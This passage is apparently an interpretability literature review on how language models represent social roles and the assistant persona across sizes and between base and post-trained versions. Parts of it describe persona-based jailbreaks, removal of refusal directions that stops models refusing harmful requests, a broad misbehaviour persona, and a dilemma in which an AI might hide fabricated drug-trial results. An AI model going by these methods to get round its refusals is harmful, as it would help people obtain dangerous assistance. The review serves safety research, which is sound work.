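The two directions nearly coincide in every model, so social scale is the largest single difference among these roles. This must be partly due to the choice of roles, which range from evicted tenants to heads of state. A list of 75 hospital jobs might well have a different first component.

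The ordering of individual roles is weaker evidence than it looks. The rank correlation between a role's level and its position on the axis is between 0.95 and 0.97 in all four models. But when Qin and colleagues shuffled the levels among the roles and rebuilt the axis each time, 13% of the shuffles in Qwen3 8B and 7% in Llama 3.1 8B gave a correlation at least as high. An axis in 4,096 dimensions can sort 75 points by almost any labels. The match with the first principal component is much less likely to occur by chance, and only about one shuffle in a thousand equalled it.

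#### What a falling share can mean

In both families the first component has a smaller share of the variance in the larger model. This share is a ratio, so it can fall because social scale contributes less variance or because everything else contributes more. Suppose that in the smaller model social scale contributes 53 units of variance and everything else contributes 47, for a share of 53%. The share falls to 46% in the larger model if social scale stays at 53 and the rest grows to 62, or if social scale shrinks to 40 and the rest stays at 47. The smaller share therefore can't show whether larger models have richer and more abstract roles, or whether social scale is less important in them. Even if the rest did grow, the growth could be finer distinctions between medicine and law, or differences in vocabulary with no bearing on what a role involves.

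The rise in effective rank adds little independent evidence. Effective rank equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of all the components, and the first component accounts for between 84 and 94% of that sum in these four models, so effective rank rises almost automatically when the first component's share falls.

The first component's share also varies more between layers of the same model than between model sizes. It ranges from 42 to 73% across the layers of Qwen3 32B and from 29 to 68% across those of Llama 3.1 70B, while the differences between sizes are only 7 and 11 points. The researchers fixed the layers in the larger models by relative depth before looking at the results, which guards against picking a convenient layer. But a role's geometry may not develop at the same relative depth in a model with 80 layers as in one with 32.

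Above all, every share comes from one kind of text, answers to the same 240 questions, and testing abstraction requires changing the text. Qin and colleagues did this, but only on the two 8B models. They wrote descriptions of actors at five levels of scale in eight domains, such as housing and finance, then built the axis from seven domains and used it to order the levels in the eighth. The average rank correlation was between 0.89 and 1.00, depending on the model and the token position. With five levels, swapping one pair of neighbours gives 0.90, so the order was nearly always right. However, the descriptions share a template. Every fifth-level actor, for example, is "one national authority" that coordinates some policy "across the country". The test therefore shows that the axis transfers to new topics, but not whether it transfers to new wording or a new format.

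Another measurement by Qin and colleagues shows why a role can be readable in two contexts without being abstract. In Qwen3 8B, an axis built at the end of the role prompt and an axis built from the answers both order the 75 roles well, yet the cosine between them is only 0.16. A classifier trained at either position would do well there but might fail at the other. Comparing sizes would require this kind of transfer test at both 8B and 32B. They also steered only the 8B models, so their results can't show whether steering improves with size.

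### A persona effect that depended on headings

*Persona Lenses* (Shin, 2026) gives reason for caution about measures that do grow with model size. Shin studied vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and measured what they wrote rather than their activations. The personas differ in one interest, which is closer to a trait than to a role.

The model receives a description of a person in about 22 attributes and a screenshot of a web page with numbered tags on its elements. It lists where that person would look and for how long. Each person comes in two versions, for example one passionate about sports and one averse to it. The persona effect for sports is the difference between the two versions in the share of viewing time spent on the sports section. It rises from 0.076 in Qwen3-VL 4B to 0.191 in Qwen3.5 9B and 0.296 in Qwen3-VL 32B.

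Shin then made copies of the pages, replacing the words that name each section's topic with neutral labels, such as "Latest" for "Sports". The headlines, product names and photographs stayed the same. The table gives the persona effect on the original pages, then on the copies.

| Interest | 4B | 9B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.076, then −0.001 | 0.191, then 0.092 | 0.296, then 0.073 |
| Fashion | 0.050, then 0.006 | 0.110, then 0.052 | 0.201, then 0.063 |
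| Finance | 0.019, then −0.001 | 0.182, then 0.113 | 0.309, then 0.088 |

About 70% of the effect at 32B disappeared. Much of the model's apparently better grasp of the person was probably a match between the word "sports" in the description and the same word on the page. The 32B model still did better than the 4B model on every interest, so size may improve more than word matching. But the 9B model kept about half of its effect and overtook the 32B model on sports and finance.

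The comparison has weaknesses. Shin added this analysis after collecting the data, and the 9B model belongs to a newer generation, so its advantage may come from better training. The copies are also harder pages, so a model might understand a sports fan well but fail to notice that a block of headlines is about sports.

When Shin had the 4B model first write a sentence or two about what the person would look at, and then list the eye movements, its persona effect came close to that of the 32B model without this step. This suggests that the 4B model had more information about the person than its first answers reflected. The extra step also made the model react to attributes that should not matter, such as a liking for knitting. Still, part of the gap between sizes seems to be in how readily a model uses a description, and measuring behaviour alone can't separate that from how well the model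 represents the description.

### What else changes with size

Models sold as the small and large versions of one product differ in more than parameter count. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't isolate parameter count. The table lists the main other differences, how each could be mistaken for an effect of size on roles, and whether comparing Pythia models removes it.

| What may differ | How it could mislead | Does Pythia hold it constant? |
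|---|---|---|
| Width | A classifier has more dimensions in which to fit its examples | No |
| Depth | Choosing the best of many layers gives more chances of a lucky result | No |
| Tokens per parameter | One size may be much nearer the end of what it can learn | No: about 4,300 at 70M and 25 at 12B |
| Data | The larger model may have read more court transcripts | Yes |
| Post-training recipe | Developers may have trained one size harder to stay in character | Yes, since all are base models |

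Models of different sizes can be at different stages of learning after the same number of training tokens. At the end of its run, Pythia's 70M model has probably learned nearly all it can, while the 12B model is still improving. Comparing them at equal token counts shows the effect of size for a given amount of training data. Comparing them at checkpoints where they predict text equally well tests whether size affects roles beyond making the model better in general. The claim that larger models hold more abstract roles could refer to either comparison, and the two could give different results.

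Training can affect the geometry of a model's activations more than size does. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) scores how far the distances between a model's activations depart from distances in a branching tree. The score doesn't measure roles, but it varies considerably among models of similar size. Typical scores run from 0.43 for Llama 3 8B Instruct to 0.63 for Qwen2.5-Math 7B. On a set of programming problems, the mathematical and coding versions of Qwen2.5 7B differ by 0.26, far more than any difference between sizes within a family. If a 7B and a 32B model had different specialist training, researchers comparing their roles could easily attribute the effects of that training to size.

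### Comparing models of different width

Cosine similarity can't compare role vectors from models of different widths, and padding the shorter vector with zeros would not help. Each network starts training from its own random weights, so the tenth number in one model's residual stream has no connection with the tenth in another's. Even two models of equal width could represent judges in the same way and still have judge vectors at right angles.

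Relations between roles can be compared across models because each relation is computed within one model's coordinates. For example, a toy model with two dimensions might represent judge as (1, 0), lawyer as (0.8, 0.6) and nurse as (0, 1), while one with three dimensions represents them as (0, 0, 2), (0, 1.2, 1.6) and (0, 3, 0). Vectors from the two models cannot be multiplied together because they have different numbers of dimensions. But in both models the cosine is 0.8 between judge and lawyer, 0.6 between lawyer and nurse, and 0 between judge and nurse. These cosines form a similarity matrix with one row and one column per role, so its size does not depend on the model's width. For 75 roles, the matrix covers 2,775 distinct pairs, and one can correlate their cosines in a small model with their cosines in a large one.

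*Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) used this method on eight instruction-tuned models with 4B to 70B parameters, two sizes from each of four families. Its matrices hold 33 directions in meaning, such as good–bad and soft–hard, rather than roles. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee computed each model's matrix twice, prompting the model once to respond as a liberal Democrat and once as a conservative Republican, and subtracted one matrix from the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the "liberal" end of the political direction lies towards "good" under the liberal prompt and towards "bad" under the conservative one.

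The differences between the two matrices correlate at 0.84 on average across all 28 pairs of models, measured three quarters of the way through the layers. Subtracting the matrices removes similarities found in any competent model, such as "kind" lying near "good", which would have made the raw matrices agree anyway. The personas are political identities, and Kozlowski and colleagues did not set out to measure the effect of size. But such a high average across models of very different sizes suggests that the smaller ones already rearrange these meanings in much the same way as the larger ones.

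#### Agreement by chance

Similarity scores between networks can rise with size for purely statistical reasons. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) examined the claim that networks converge on a common representation as they grow, and identified two sources of spurious agreement. First, several common measures give unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of samples. A study of 75 roles in thousands of dimensions has this problem. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which can improve by chance as the number of comparisons grows. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with 70B this way would involve 2,560 pairs of layers, and deeper models would involve more.

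Their remedy is to measure how much agreement arises by chance, with no real correspondence. For roles, one would keep the small model's matrix fixed and shuffle the role names in the large model's matrix, so that "judge" in one might be matched with "nurse" in the other. Repeating this many times gives a range of chance scores. A real score below, say, the 95th percentile of that range counts as zero, and scores above it are rescaled so that perfect agreement is still 1. If the reported score is the highest across all pairs of layers, the score for each shuffle must also be the highest across all pairs.

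After this correction, most of the convergence that earlier work had found in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement on which items are close neighbours remained. Comparing neighbours also has a practical advantage for roles, because the overlap expected by chance doesn't depend on model width. If we pick the five roles nearest to the judge from the other 74 roles, two unrelated models will share 5/74 of them on average, or about 7%.

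Even a well-calibrated match between two models' matrices would not show that either model's roles are abstract. Both models could arrange judge, lawyer and nurse identically because they track the same legal and medical words. Testing for abstraction requires a transfer test within each model, which gives each model a score that can be compared without aligning their coordinates. Comparing the matrices shows only whether the large model arranges roles the same way as the small one.

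### The missing base models

All the role and persona measurements described here come from post-trained models. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) doesn't show how size affects roles, because it covers only one model from each of three families. A limited search found no study that measures role or persona vectors across several sizes of one family of base models.

Even a clear result on everyday roles would not distinguish between selection, addition and late expression, since all three predict better transfer in larger models. Their predictions differ on the assistant role in base models, but the Qwen and Llama models that Qin and colleagues used can't test this difference because their developers had already trained them to be assistants.

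## Role directions shared by base and post-trained models

If post-training selects an assistant role that the base model can already play, the two models should share a direction for that role. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues mapped hundreds of roles in post-trained models and then tested whether base models have the same structure.

### The main direction among 275 roles

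Lu and colleagues studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Their list of 275 roles includes lawyer, tutor and consultant, but also ghost, hive and procrastinator, which are closer to characters or traits than to roles in the strict sense. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different prompts, for a total of 1,200 answers. Each model also answered 1,200 times as itself, either without a system prompt or with one such as "Respond as yourself". GPT-4.1-mini classified each answer as full role-play, partial role-play (the model adopted the role but still identified as an AI) or no role-play. The researchers averaged the middle-layer activations separately for full and partial role-play, so a role could have two averages.

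After subtracting the overall mean, Lu and colleagues computed the principal components of these averages. One end of the first component has characters such as bard, ghost and leviathan, and the other has evaluator, reviewer and consultant. To compare models of different widths, they measured how closely each role aligned with the component in each model and correlated those values between models. The correlation is above 0.92 for every pair of models. On the second component, Qwen and Llama correlate at 0.89, but Gemma's correlations with them are below 0.61.

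On the first component, the models' default answers lie almost at the professional end, 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. On the next nine components, they lie between 27% and 50% of the way in. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average of all fully played roles. At the middle layer, the axis has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in all three models.

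The list of roles partly determines this result. Qin and colleagues studied 75 social roles and found that the first component was social scale. A list that includes bards and ghosts is likely to produce a contrast between fantastical and professional speakers instead. The agreement between models is informative because each model wrote its own answers, but some agreement is expected, since any competent model will write a bard's answers in a different style from a consultant's.

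Steering experiments suggest that the axis affects how a model identifies itself, as well as its style. When Lu and colleagues told Gemma to act as a judge and asked who it was, it called itself "Judge LawBot" and explained that it was an AI. When they steered it away from the assistant, it answered, "I am the gavel". Across 50 professional roles, steering in this direction made all three models more likely to stop identifying as AIs. Qwen often invented a human past, with a birthplace and years of experience, while Gemma tended to use nonhuman names.

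### A base model reading the same answers

In their first base-model test, Lu and colleagues ran answers from the post-trained Gemma 2 27B through its base model and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the post-trained model. The default assistant again fell at one end of the first component. They conclude that the main differences between characters probably already exist in the base model and come from the pretraining text.

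They also report that each role's average activations in the two models have a cosine above 0.99. This is weaker evidence of shared role directions than it seems, because these are plain averages with no comparison condition subtracted, and all of a model's activations tend to share a large common part. Suppose a role's average is (10, 1, 0) in the base model and (10, 0, 1) in the post-trained one. The cosine between the averages is 100/101, or about 0.99, even though the parts specific to the role, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), are at right angles. The components are better evidence because the researchers subtracted the overall mean before computing them.

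The first component matches closely between the two models, but the roles nearest its ends mostly differ. The paper lists five roles at each end for each model, and only bohemian, bard and engineer appear in both models' lists. The two columns may be swapped, because the list labelled "base" is identical to the one the paper gives elsewhere for the post-trained Gemma, but a swap would not change the overlap.

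A more serious objection is that the base model only read answers that its post-trained version had written. Those answers already worded a bard's role differently from a consultant's, and the base model only had to register the differences. Post-training also starts from the base model's weights, so the two networks would process the same text similarly even if neither used this component to play a role. A stronger test would build the components from text written by people in those roles or by the base model itself. One could also run the answers through an untrained network. If its first component orders the roles in the same way, the order comes largely from vocabulary.

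### Steering base models with the post-trained axis

In the second test, Lu and colleagues checked whether the axis affects what a base model writes. They extracted it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models. Base models don't reliably answer questions about themselves, so the researchers supplied the beginning of a self-description, such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 continuations of each opening at each steering strength and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort them into categories.

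Steering towards the assistant made both models write more often as people in supportive professions, such as therapists and consultants, and much less often about a religious or spiritual purpose. Agreeable traits such as friendliness and kindness became more common in both. The other changes differed between models. The speakers in Gemma's text became less outgoing and less anxious, while those in Llama's became less creative and curious.

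The late-expression account predicts that steering a base model towards the assistant will do little, so this result counts somewhat against it. However, the speakers in these continuations are people with ordinary jobs, and all three accounts predict that a base model represents such people. The result doesn't show that either base model could already play an AI speaker that writes only its own turns. Lu and colleagues similarly suggest that the axis mostly comes from helpful human characters and gains other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. This fits the version of selection in which the base model contains ingredients for the assistant and post-training makes some addition to them.

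The test also used a vector computed from the post-trained model. It shows that the base model's later layers respond to that vector, but the base model might never produce the same direction itself, and an assistant vector built from the base model's own activations might point in a different direction.

Steering a base model doesn't always work this well. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) studies a persona of broad misbehaviour in Qwen2.5. This persona is closer to a trait than to a role. It was readable in the base model, but steering towards it mainly made the text incoherent. The late-expression account predicts this kind of gap between reading a persona and steering towards it, but the paper doesn't claim to have found a circuit that causes the gap. The difference from the Assistant Axis result could come from the direction, the model or the prompts.

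### An assistant from learned vectors

The LessWrong forum post *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* uses a more direct method to get an assistant from a base model. It freezes all the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base and trains only a set of steering vectors, using gradient descent on example conversations. Some runs used one vector for each of the 36 layers. The best used three per layer, added at different points in the layer's computation, for a total of 276,000 numbers, compared with about four billion weights in the model.

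With these vectors, the base model followed instructions, referred to itself as an AI assistant and often stopped at the end of its turn. On 25 short tasks graded by Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored close to the post-trained Qwen3-4B. Its main weakness was ending its turns. With one of the best sets of vectors, it typically lasted six to eight exchanges before it began writing the user's messages too. The author warns against relying too much on the scores, because a set trained on 1,250 conversations seemed better in use than one trained on 100, but the grades did not reflect this.

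The experiment is evidence against the strongest version of the addition hypothesis. A vector that is the same at every token can't compute an answer or determine when the answer is complete, so those abilities must come mostly from the frozen weights. Stopping may have needed only a small change, because the token that ends an assistant's turn here also marks the end of a document in pretraining. The vectors may have just made the model treat a finished answer as a finished document.

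The title is stronger than the evidence supports, though. The author trained the vectors on an instruction-tuning dataset with nearly the same objective as instruction tuning, so the method is better described as post-training with very few parameters. Gradient descent can also produce any vector that makes assistant text more probable, and that vector need not lie along the direction in which the base model represents an assistant. Comparing the learned vectors with a difference of average activations at the same layers would test this.

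The post compares the vectors with the model's representations of single words, but the results are hard to interpret. Vectors trained on up to 5,000 conversations were closest to "user", while those trained on 20,000 were closest to "assistant" but were worse at ending the assistant's turn. This may be because the vectors were trained to predict both sides of the conversation, so some of their limited capacity went to the user's messages.

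### Chatbot text before post-training

Chatbot transcripts in the training text could also explain why a base model can play an assistant. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and Qwen3 in 2025, after people had posted many ChatGPT conversations online. The models' developers released the weights but not the training text, so outsiders can't measure how much of that text came from chatbots or from instruction data.

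Olmo 3's base model was trained on a substantial amount of instruction data. According to Ettinger and colleagues, its midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens is 1.1% Tulu 3 SFT, a collection of example requests and answers that Ai2 built for instruction tuning, and 5.0% Flan, a collection of older language tasks rewritten as instructions. The Tulu 3 SFT portion is about 1.1 billion tokens, roughly a third as many as in the Instruct model's later instruction-tuning run. The long-context stage after midtraining combines long documents with more of the midtraining data.

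Tulu 3 SFT was also used to train the learned vectors for Qwen3-4B. If someone repeated that experiment on the finished Olmo 3 base model, the vectors might only reproduce conversations that the model had already trained on. Even the last checkpoint before midtraining would have trained on some chatbot conversations, because recent web pages include ones that users have copied.

Instruction datasets differ in how well they teach the assistant role. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists Flan as the instruction data in OLMo 2's midtraining pool. Flan mostly pairs tasks with short answers, so it probably teaches a model to complete tasks on request more than to hold a conversation as an AI.

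Pythia offers a cleaner test because its training data, the Pile, predates ChatGPT and contains no transcripts from modern chatbots. The Pile does contain people helping one another on Stack Exchange and in Ubuntu chat logs, as well as stories about computers that talk. If a Pythia model had a direction for an AI speaker that answers a question and then waits, human writing and older fiction would be enough to produce one. A failure to find one would be harder to interpret, since Pythia models are also weaker than Olmo 3. It would be more informative if the same model had clear directions for everyday roles such as judge, because a general lack of ability could not then fully explain the failure.

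Researchers could also vary the training text deliberately, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* does. It trains models on several versions of a pretraining corpus and then gives every model the same fine-tuning, so later differences come from pretraining. Comparing a similar pair of models, one trained with chatbot transcripts and one without, would show how much of an assistant direction depends on the transcripts.

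### Features that carry over

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which approximate each activation as a sum of a few learned features, provide evidence about the network's activations in general. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained one SAE on a base model and another on its chat version. They then replaced the activations in a middle layer with each SAE's approximation and measured how much worse the model predicted text.

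Mistral-7B-Instruct has a normal loss of 1.70. Replacing a layer's activations with reconstructions from the SAE trained on that model raises the loss to 1.78, and using the SAE trained on the base model raises it to 1.80. Replacing the activations with zeros raises it to 10.37, so both SAEs preserve about 99% of the layer's contribution. The base model's SAE is somewhat less efficient. It uses an average of 126 features per token, compared with 101, and captures 61% of the variance in activations, compared with 69%.

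Kissane and colleagues found a similar match in Qwen 1.5 0.5B but not in Gemma v1 2B, where post-training had changed the weights unusually much. They excluded tokens with very large activations because neither model's SAE could reconstruct these activations from the other model. Such tokens made up less than 1% of the total and were mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks.

The result is only weak evidence about roles. Most of these measurements used the Pile, where features specific to a chat assistant would seldom be active. When the researchers used Mistral's own answers to about 50 instructions, both SAEs did worse, though the base model's SAE still did about as well as the other. More importantly, the loss is an average over every token, and grammar and topic account for most of it, so post-training could completely change the direction for one role while barely changing the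 average. Kissane and colleagues raise the same problem when they ask why chat models refuse requests that base models answer if the two models' activations are so similar.

### Truthfulness and refusal

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that post-training preserved the direction for truthfulness but changed the one for refusal. Neither is a role, since truthfulness is a property of statements and refusal is a behaviour, although refusal is part of what people expect from an AI assistant.

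Their main models are Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's Instruct version of it, and an SFT version that Ai2 trained from the same base. To find the truthfulness direction, they subtracted the average activation on false statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" from the average on true ones. The directions from the three models are very similar. A probe trained on the base model classified statements from the Instruct model's activations with 81 to 99% accuracy, depending on the topic, within four points of the Instruct model's own probe. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction switched the Instruct model's answers between "true" and "false" about as well as its own direction did.

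Refusal gave a different result. Du and colleagues computed each model's refusal direction by subtracting its average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with the directions from both post-trained models. They then removed each direction while the model responded to 100 harmful requests, and added it while the model responded to 100 harmless ones. The table gives the percentage of requests refused, judged by opening phrases such as "I can't".

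| Model | Harmful: unaltered | Harmful: own direction removed | Harmful: base direction removed | Harmless: own direction added | Harmless: base direction added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21 | 17 | 17 | 59 | 59 |
| SFT | 99 | 79 | 99 | 100 | 85 |
| Instruct | 98 | 1 | 95 | 100 | 8 |

The base model has a direction that can make it refuse. The same direction works well in the SFT model but has almost no effect on the Instruct model, which depends heavily on a direction of its own. Ai2 and Meta trained their versions separately, so the SFT model is not an earlier stage of the Instruct model, and the difference between them can't show when in post-training the change happened.

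Du and colleagues report more success in the opposite direction, with refusal directions from post-trained models working in base models. Lu and colleagues tested the Assistant Axis in the same way, taking it from post-trained models and adding it to base models. But refusal directions transfer this way even though the base model's own refusal direction hardly affects the Instruct model. An effect in base models is therefore not enough to show that post-training kept the base model's assistant direction.

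The assistant role may combine directions already present in the base model with directions added in post-training. Distinguishing true statements from false ones helps a network predict many kinds of text, and so does recognising how a consultant or a tutor talks. Text in which an AI declines a dangerous request was rare before chatbots, so learning about it would have improved predictions much less in pretraining. If this explanation is right, the directions for the assistant's professional manner could survive post-training largely unchanged, while post-training adds new ones for its habits as an AI.

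### Three claims about reuse

A direction can exist in the base model and steer the post-trained model without the post-trained model relying on it, though discussions of reuse often conflate these three properties. Llama's refusal direction, for example, exists in the base model and steers the SFT model, but neither post-trained model needs it to refuse harmful requests.

Showing that a direction exists in the base model requires measuring that model, preferably on text that its post-trained version didn't write. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts its persona directions from a post-trained model, so "pre-existing" in the title means only that the directions were there before some further fine-tuning. The paper doesn't establish whether pretraining or post-training created them. For the assistant role, the best evidence so far is the match between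 components in the two Gemma models, but both were measured on the same answers from a post-trained model.

Testing the second claim requires taking a vector from the base model and adding it to the post-trained one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that trait vectors from Olmo 3's pretraining pass this test, though some of the earliest have almost no effect. None of the studies discussed here applies the test to the assistant role. Lu and colleagues could do so with fairly little extra work, because they have already run the base Gemma on both the default answers and the answers in other roles. The difference between its average activations on the two sets would give a base-model version of the axis, which they could add to the post-trained Gemma.

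The third claim needs an intervention on the direction while the post-trained model is behaving normally. Lu and colleagues came closest with activation capping, which sets a minimum for the activation's position along the Assistant Axis. With **v** as the axis scaled to length 1 and τ as the minimum, the rule is

**h** ← **h** − **v** · min(**h** · **v** − τ, 0)

If **v** is (1, 0, 0) and τ is 2, an activation of (0.5, 1, 1) becomes (2, 1, 1), while (3, 1, 1) stays the same. The researchers set the minimum, τ, near the default assistant's average and applied it at 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama. They tested prompts that ask for harmful help from a character likely to agree, such as an extremist. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% with no loss in overall performance on four tests of ability.

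This is good evidence that the harmless behaviour of Qwen and Llama depends partly on their position along the axis. But Lu and colleagues took that axis from the post-trained models and compared components with a base model only in Gemma, which they did not cap. Capping a post-trained model along a direction from its own base model would test reuse directly. If this blocked as many harmful responses as capping along the post-trained axis, it would support selection and late expression over addition. If it had as little effect as the base refusal direction has in Llama Instruct, the model would rely on something that post-training had built or moved, even if a similar-looking direction had existed since pretraining.

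## What post-training adds to roles

Post-training gave Llama 3.1 Instruct a refusal direction quite unlike the one in its base model, so post-training can create new structure for at least one assistant behavior. Showing the same for a role is harder. A new representation would support the addition account, while an existing one that gained a new use or more influence would be closer to late expression. Both changes can produce the same answers, so researchers can't distinguish them by measuring answers alone.

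### Features specific to chat models

One way to search for new representations is to use a crosscoder, the tool with which Bayazit and colleagues compared pretraining checkpoints. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used one to compare the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B with that of its chat version. Its shared list has 73,728 features, each with one vector for the base model and another for the chat model. If the chat model's vector is long and the base model's is close to zero, the feature helps to describe only the chat model. The researchers measure this with

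Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖**d**chat‖ − ‖**d**base‖) / max(‖**d**chat‖, ‖**d**base‖))

where **d**chat and **d**base are the two vectors. Vectors of equal length give 0.5, while lengths of 2 and 0.1 give 0.975. Features above 0.9 count as chat-only, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared.

Minder and colleagues found that the usual way of training a crosscoder produces many of the chat-only features by mistake, though earlier researchers suspected that fine-tuning had introduced them. To keep few features active, the training adds a penalty for each one, equal to the feature's activation times the summed lengths of its two vectors, one for each model. Suppose both models represent apologies, but the base model does so more weakly. Shortening the base model's vector to zero may reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error, and apologies will then look like a chat-only feature.

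The other mistake can happen even if both models represent apologies equally. With vectors of length 1 and an activation of 2, the penalty for one shared feature is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The penalty for two separate features, one for each model, is 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1), which is also 4. The penalty therefore doesn't favor one shared feature over a duplicated pair. Minder and colleagues replaced it with BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active features per token. A duplicated pair then counts toward the limit twice.

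To detect false chat-only features, they calculate what multiple β of a feature's chat vector best fits the base model's activations, do the same for the chat model, and divide:

ν = β(base) / β(chat)

Suppose a feature fires on 100 tokens. If its concept is present in the chat model's activations on all 100, and equally strong in the base model's activations on 60 of them, ν is 0.6. A feature that is truly specific to the chat model has a ν near 0. The researchers calculate ν separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs, to detect duplicated features, and for the part it misses, to detect wrongly shortened vectors. The table gives the number of features that looked specific to the more heavily trained model, with the number that failed this check in brackets.

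| Models compared | Usual penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 (2,132) | 134 (1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 (1,210) | 97 (13) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 (1,071) | 17 (2) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical fine-tuning | 246 (235) | 0 |
| A 1.5B reasoning model, before and after prolonged reinforcement learning | 59 (58) | 0 |

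The 134 features in Gemma are only about 0.2% of the list, but post-training may have added more than this suggests. BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared features. A feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it takes priority over one that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. The count also depends on the threshold. If the only requirement is that both values of ν are low, 301 features pass at a threshold of 0.2 and 979 at 0.4.

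Much of the difference between the two models also lies outside the list. The researchers took the base model's activations during 512 chats, added the contributions of chosen features, and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. They measured how far the next-token probabilities were from the chat model's own. Adding all the features reduced this difference by 78% over nine tokens near the start of the answer and by 59% over whole answers. Over whole answers, though, adding the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced it slightly more than adding the features did.

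The features that survived are mostly about what a user is asking for and how an assistant ought to respond. One fires on requests for harmful instructions, another on stereotypes, and others on false claims by the user, missing information, and requests for a summary. Another feature, which marks the limits of the model's knowledge, responds strongly to a question about the current price of gold but not to one about what determines that price. When the researchers added the harmful-request feature to the chat model's activations on a question about making cheese, the model first said it could not provide instructions, then gave some. The chat model's later layers therefore respond to this feature, though this test doesn't establish whether a similar direction would have worked in the base model.

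Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires in different places. Each crosscoder feature has the same activation value in both models, so if post-training changes when a feature fires, the crosscoder has to list it twice, once for each model. The version with the usual penalty contained 109 such pairs with cosine similarities above 0.9. In 60% of them, the two features fired mostly in different contexts, which suggests that post-training gave an old representation a new use. In the BatchTopK version, no chat-only feature had such a close match among the shared and base-only features. This is some evidence that the chat-only features are new, but the base model might still represent the same concepts through combinations of other features.

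The chat model's activations are larger overall, so even the shared features have longer vectors there. Each layer of a transformer rescales the residual stream before using it, so uniform growth would not give any feature more influence relative to the others, and therefore would not provide the strengthening that late expression requires.

### User, assistant and system

Unlike a judge's writing, a chat message often doesn't show its author's role. "Could you explain that again?" might come from a user or an assistant. Chat models therefore use a template that puts special markers around each message and labels its source as the user, the assistant or, for standing instructions, the system. A base model may never have seen these markers, so showing that it represents judges and nurses is only weak evidence that it can distinguish a user from an assistant in this format.

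About 40% of the chat-only features in Gemma fire mainly on the chat template's markers. In one test, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations at these markers and the base model's everywhere else. This brought the output about as close to the chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 features that leaned most towards the chat model. Much of what makes the chat model behave differently from the base model is therefore present at the boundaries between messages.

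This could mean that post-training taught the model about conversational roles, or only how to read unfamiliar markers. A base model might track who is speaking in a play, where names and colons mark the speakers, but fail to do so in a chat template. The crosscoder would then show chat-only features even though the base model could already distinguish speakers. The Llama comparison reduces this worry a little. The researchers replaced several of Llama's special markers with line breaks and hash signs, and BatchTopK still found 97 chat-only features in the 8B model.

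A chat model might also rely on a shortcut instead of representing the role. In ordinary training data, the system message comes first, then the user's message, then the assistant's answer. The system gives rules, the user makes requests, and the assistant writes long, tidy answers. Each role's marker nearly always appears with the same position and kind of text, so a model can fit the data by learning any of the three. To separate them, researchers would have to place the same sentence in different roles at the same position, then in the same role at different positions. If the model's activations varied with position but not role, a vector labelled "system" would represent "near the beginning".

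Two of Gemma's features track something more specific than a marker or a position. One responds to questions about personal experience. Its peak activation is 57 for "When were you scared?" and 16 for "When are people scared?", although the two questions have the same markers and almost the same position. The other fires after the assistant has refused, even if the question was where Paris is, and nearly all of its activity is on the markers. The features therefore carry information about whom the user is addressing and what the assistant has just done. Neither comparison puts the same words in both the user's turn and the assistant's turn, so neither shows that the model has a general representation of the two roles.

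### A persona installed before post-training

Pretraining can also include an assistant marker, which avoids the problem of an unfamiliar format. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* inserts short comments into about 10% of the documents in a pretraining corpus. Each comment follows a special assistant marker and responds in the first person to the preceding text, using a written constitution of values. The comments average 53 tokens, and together they add only 0.55% to the training text. The largest models have 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. One version was trained with the comments throughout pretraining, another with them only in midtraining, and a control without them.

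All the models then received the same fine-tuning on 300,000 single-turn conversations. The answers expressed the same values as the comments, often by reflecting on the request in the first person. Moral dilemmas with two options tested whether the values carried over to new situations. In one, an AI discovers that a trial of a life-saving drug used fabricated results, and must either report this or hide it so that patients keep the drug. The score is how often the model gives the riskier option the higher probability.

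After fine-tuning, the 3B model trained on the comments from the start chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the control. The model trained on them only in midtraining did no better than the control. In a smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, early comments reduced risky choices by only about 2 points. The larger experiment used both a bigger model and more training text, so it's unclear which caused the larger effect.

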